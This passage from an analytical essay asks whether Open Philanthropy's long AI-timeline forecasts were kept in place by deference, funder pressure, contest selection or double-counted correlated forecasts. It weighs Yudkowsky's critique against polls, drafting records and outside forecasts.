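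Deference to Cotra could not by itself have kept the median at 2050, because she had already moved her own to about 2040. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky, two other popular choices to defer to, expected advanced AI much sooner than she did. People could also adopt her method and arrive at a different date. In the 2021 question session with Cotra, Kokotajlo said he explained his timelines to people as "like Ajeya's, except...", and his median was about 2032.

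In the same session, Cotra gave a less suspicious reason why a forecast might outlast good criticism. She thought a critic could change her mind fairly easily with new facts or a better model of something she had simplified, but that most large disagreements came from intuitions about how to weigh considerations, which often took a lot of face-to-face time to change. Colleagues and friends get that time, unlike strangers. Yudkowsky wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that he had predicted his long critique of her report would have roughly no effect on Open Philanthropy, so he did not try harder.

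The former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI agreed that some communities had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy. The researcher guessed that its reputation for good thinking mattered more than its control of funding, and said that many people deferred to Yudkowsky for the same reason. If that is right, Cotra's report would have been almost as influential from a respected institute that made no grants.

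### Conformity and private views

Yudkowsky's charge covers the foundation's staff as well as its grantees. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* he called them earnest people who had failed to keep "what plays well with our funders and friends" from influencing their beliefs. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has written about deference in effective altruism, replied that he had seen the reports as honest attempts to find the truth and let others argue with the reasoning. He granted that having a big funder publish them was a complication, but a minor one.

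The former researcher described a conversation that counts against deliberate pressure. While their centre had a grant from Open Philanthropy, they asked a staff member for an opinion, and the staff member declined to give one in case grantees adjusted their own views to match. The researcher found this frustrating and argued that the grantees were far too opinionated to copy anyone, but admitted that some researchers might have conformed anyway. This is only one conversation, and it conflicts with Yudkowsky's memory of staff telling him the foundation's view. Different employees may have behaved differently. Withholding opinions would also have achieved little once Cotra's draft was public.

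A 2023 comment on Davidson's model seems at first to support Yudkowsky. The commenter had the "deeply concerning impression" that timelines at Open Philanthropy, and at the average funder, were two to three times as long as the median safety researcher's. If funders' median was about 2040, the researchers' would have been between 2029 and 2032. The commenter also guessed that most safety researchers would put the training requirement for AGI between 10<sup>29</sup> and 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP, while Davidson's default was 10<sup>36</sup>.

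But a gap that large is evidence against conformity. Many safety researchers depended on these funders, and if they had adopted the funders' dates, there would have been little gap to complain about. The complaint fits a different failing, that funders heard the researchers' shorter dates and discounted them. The commenter suspected that funders did this because people who expect AI soon are more likely to take up safety research. Another participant accepted that bias but thought the opposite one was stronger outside the field, where people avoid predicting AI soon for fear of sounding like crackpots. Both were giving impressions, and neither had a survey of funders to compare with one of researchers.

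There is better evidence that people's public timelines were longer than their private ones. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important enough to get involved in but not that it was dangerous. The philosopher Will MacAskill remembered close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff having timelines of 10 to 20 years around then, after the program AlphaGo had beaten the world's best Go players. He had the impression that people around the foundation generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

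Secrecy of this kind would have made long medians look more popular than they were. It would not have misled Open Philanthropy in the same way, because the people keeping quiet in public were its own advisers. Their motive also differs from the one Yudkowsky alleges. They were worried about speeding up AI, and there is no sign that they feared losing money or status. One reader wished that people would publish hashes of beliefs they cannot share. A hash is a short code computed from a text that conceals the text but lets its author prove later what it said. A few hashes from 2018 would have been better evidence of what people believed then than everyone's recollections.

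### The Oxford poll

Yudkowsky had also accused Oxford's effective altruists of holding bad timelines. Toby Ord answered in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* with the results of an exercise he had run in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people, including many of its well-known staff but not its director, Nick Bostrom, each drew a curve showing the probability that AGI would exist by each future year. They did not see one another's curves while drawing. Their medians were:

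2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079

The middle of these medians is 2034, only 17 years after the exercise, and Ord's was one of the three at that year. Yudkowsky had said elsewhere in the discussion that he would count Ord, but not Bostrom, among the people he meant.

Five of the eight medians fall within four years of one another, so these colleagues had probably influenced each other before they drew anything. The poll, taken three years before Cotra's draft, shows that at least one prominent group near the funder began with much earlier dates. Finding out whether her report moved those dates later would have required a second poll in 2021. The institute's public work did not promote a distant date either. A 2017 report it helped produce for Finland's foreign ministry cited a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040.

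Yudkowsky offered MacAskill as his main example of the Oxford group. MacAskill said that his views on timelines at the time had been wrong, but that nobody should take them as Oxford's.

### Prizes and contracts

All six winners of Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest argued for later dates or less danger. With unbiased judges, the chance of that would be about 1.6% if half the strong entries took that side, and 26% if 80% did. To tell biased judging from a lopsided field, someone would have to sort all the entries by direction and have outsiders grade them.

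Yudkowsky compares the result to telling a dictatorship that it needs two Stalins, which is a safe criticism because it asks the rulers to go further in the direction they already favour. The judges' own forecasts support him. Their probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, all below even odds, although Cotra's median for transformative AI had been about 2040 since the previous year. No judge would have started out close to the view of an essay that argued for 2030. One of the organisers had told a commenter beforehand that they hoped the contest would be a small push against groupthink, but that the judges might fail to recognise an excellent point from someone with a radically different worldview.

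When Open Philanthropy announced the winners, it again rewarded disagreement in the same direction. It gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 persuasion tournament, whose results it called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Participants had mostly expected slower progress than the foundation's staff. In December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, Open Philanthropy had also recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research. Nobody in the 2025 discussion named a prize of that size for an outsider who argued that AI would come sooner.

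One innocent explanation for this pattern is that a foundation near the bottom of Karnofsky's 10–50% range for urgent action, with a large and unusual bet on AI, would learn most from an argument that the bet was a mistake. Even so, a funder that pays mainly for one kind of challenge will hear more of that kind, whatever its reason.

But selection cannot have shaped the tournament forecasts. Open Philanthropy says it did not fund the tournament specifically, and its grants to the institute came afterwards.

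### Counting one forecast several times

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that everyone was treating everyone else's dates as independent when most of what the community knew came from about ten people. This would make people overconfident and lead groups of friends to settle on similar dates without good reason. A commenter cited laboratory experiments by Anderson and Holt (1998), in which people made decisions in turn after seeing earlier ones. When the first few people got misleading evidence, later ones sometimes gave the same wrong answer, even though the evidence had improved by then.

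The forecasts Open Philanthropy used had many ties of this kind, through advisers such as Amodei and Christiano and through the inputs Cotra and Davidson shared.

A standard formula gives the cost of such links. If *n* equally good forecasts have errors with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, their average is only as accurate as the average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasts. Karnofsky's 2021 summary linked nine analyses. If the correlation between their errors was 0.5, which is only a guess, the nine were worth 1.8 independent ones. A reader who took them as independent would expect the error of the average to be a third of a single forecast's error, when it would really be about three-quarters.

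Double counting makes people too sure of a date, but it does not explain why the date was 2050. The linked reports also disagreed, since Davidson's 2021 median fell after 2100 and his 2023 model gave about 2040. Karnofsky did not sound overconfident either. He gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060, but added that he could sympathise with someone who said 25% or 75%.

Since the foundation had no institutional view, it may never have had a single date for others to copy. Schukraft, one of its staff, suggested that his team might start regularly surveying senior leaders to see how their answers varied. If nobody had done this earlier, there is no internal record of how the leaders' views changed between 2016 and 2022. Such a record would provide the most direct test of the claim that long medians sustained themselves.

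### The draft of December 2021

Yudkowsky thinks Open Philanthropy's opinions followed what its staff could say without getting contemptuous looks, and that ChatGPT suddenly changed what they could say. If he is right, the foundation's forecast dates should have stayed late until November 2022 and moved earlier afterwards.

Publication dates seem to fit this prediction. Davidson's 2023 model came out two months after ChatGPT, and a cynic could suspect that the foundation held it back until short timelines were respectable.

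The drafting dates do not fit the cynic's account. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the engineer recalled that Davidson had a basic spreadsheet version by December 2021, then spent a year adding features, answering reviewers and checking whether the results held up under other assumptions. According to the engineer, the report was essentially final well before ChatGPT. The former researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI argued separately that, for the cynic to be right, a large and timid organisation would have had to notice the change of mood, revise its strategy, tell its staff, and revive, polish and approve a suppressed report, all within two months.

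Both witnesses were friendly to the foundation, and a dated copy of the spreadsheet would be better evidence than either account. But Cotra's public move to 2040 also came before ChatGPT, so two of the foundation's main forecasters had moved to earlier dates while most people still thought such dates were eccentric.

One drawback of the long review was that the foundation's latest detailed public estimate stayed at 2050 from September 2020 until Cotra's update in 2022, even though a model with an earlier date existed for part of that time. Slow publication can keep an old date in circulation even if everyone involved is eager to correct it.

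### Did almost everyone make the same mistake?

The funder's median may have been late only because nearly everyone underestimated AI. If so, people with no connection to Open Philanthropy should have made similar or larger errors. Conformity would instead make forecasts cluster around the funder's date among people close to the funder and vary more among those further from it.

| Forecasters | Year | Connection to Open Philanthropy | Median |
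|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | 2016 | Little or none for most | 2061 |
| Staff of the Future of Humanity Institute | 2017 | Same intellectual movement | 2034 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Employee | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, using their inputs in Cotra's model | 2022 | Tournament without its specific funding | About 2090 |

The two groups with the weakest connection gave the latest dates, the reverse of what Yudkowsky's theory suggests. The definitions differ, though, and that can move a median by decades. The researchers also answered four years before Cotra's draft, so a median around mid-century was an ordinary opinion before Open Philanthropy had commissioned anything.

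A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pressed this point by citing the tournament's forecasts of training costs, which were far below Cotra's. If the superforecasters had adjusted their answers to please the foundation, they should have given higher numbers. Yudkowsky suggested that they might instead have sensed which direction of disagreement the foundation wanted to hear. The commenter replied that one could as easily invent the opposite story, in which a funder wants outsiders to sound extreme so that its own views look moderate. A theory that explains both agreement and disagreement with the funder explains very little. Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying he should put somewhat more weight on the possibility that the superforecasters had honestly produced a terrible forecast.

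General underestimation does not explain why Open Philanthropy, which knew and often funded the people with short timelines, stayed closer to outside opinion than they did. It also does not rule out social pressure. Researchers, investors and superforecasters may all have avoided early dates partly because such dates sounded foolish, which would help explain why nearly everyone was wrong. The foundation's staff could have felt that pressure as much as anyone, but it would have come from the wider world rather than from Open Philanthropy's money.

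If the foundation's support had been holding the long median up, the median should have fallen when the foundation changed its mind, but two later forecasts were still long. By 2026 the foundation's leaders were spending as though transformative AI might be only a few years away, yet the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still gave a median of 2050 for AGI, if it arrives this century. Matthew Barnett, who had tested "Platt's law" against old forecasts, wrote in December 2025 that about 2050 was still reasonable for Cotra's strict definition of transformative AI, and that his own median was around 2045.

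It is also too early to be sure how wrong the date was. Yudkowsky says that his real answer to Cotra was that nobody knows. But in 2017 he made a not very serious bet, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. One commenter read these as a median of 2028 to 2030, and thought this guess would prove better than Cotra's if AI able to kill everyone and run the economy by itself arrived before 2037. The commenter gave that a 55% chance.

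### Could short medians now sustain themselves?

Respectable opinion has moved toward earlier dates. Astral Codex Ten describes a discussion that now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates left to people who expect current methods to fail. Someone with a median of 2060 may now face the embarrassment that someone with a median of 2030 faced in 2018, so the same pressures that could have kept forecasts late could now keep them early.

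Deference is the easiest of these to document. Cotra, by then a grantmaker, wrote that she now deferred heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research. She thought they understood the arguments as well as anyone and had far more experience using the newest systems. AI agents were still useless to her personally, which suggested later dates, but she could not tell whether it was a warning that impressive test scores would not carry over to the real world. She was "largely deferring to the consensus in my local social circle" that this did not matter much.

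She also had better reasons than her friends' opinions. She had expected the agent benchmarks the foundation funded to last two to three years before AI mastered them, but by the end of 2024 they looked likely to last only 12 to 18 months.

Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, so here a funder is deferring to its own grantee, which could create a new feedback loop. If grantmakers take their urgency from the engineers they fund, and the funding makes those engineers more prominent, the engineers' timelines will spread whether or not they are right. No one has shown that this is happening. Repeating Clarke's survey with an added question about who pays each respondent would be a cheap way to check.

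Many of the short forecasts also share a source. METR's measurements help support Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027, Cotra's predictions and the Coefficient Giving chief executive's case for faster progress, so an error in METR's method would affect all three.

Selection can also favour early dates. A commenter on Clarke's 2022 post noted that about 70% of philosophers of religion lean toward believing in God, compared with 16% of all philosophers surveyed, probably because believers are more likely to choose the subject. People who expect AI soon have a similar reason to choose AI safety. Early dates may also attract more attention. An author of *AI 2027* recalled that discussions had convinced him to include the year in the title, and one supporter doubted that other titles would have attracted as many readers. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* argues that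 the dates people usually report from surveys of researchers are earlier than a fuller analysis supports.

Some forecasters try to limit the copying. According to a footnote in *Broad Timelines*, one usually states probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone, to avoid "deference cascades". Taking other people's views into account would widen that forecaster's distribution and make its median later, but would also raise the chance of very early arrival.

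A forecast that people repeat out of deference can still be right. Another commenter on Clarke's post remembered more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to reach a particular milestone. Almost none could explain why, and the commenter traced the prediction to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI reached the milestone about a year later.

Events do test short medians soon, which is a safeguard that long medians lack. A median of 2028 will look doubtful by 2030 if the forecast AI has not arrived, while a median of 2050 might not clearly fail at any point in the 2020s. Cotra already gives less weight to the views of AI company employees than to those of METR's engineers, partly because some of those employees had predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025.
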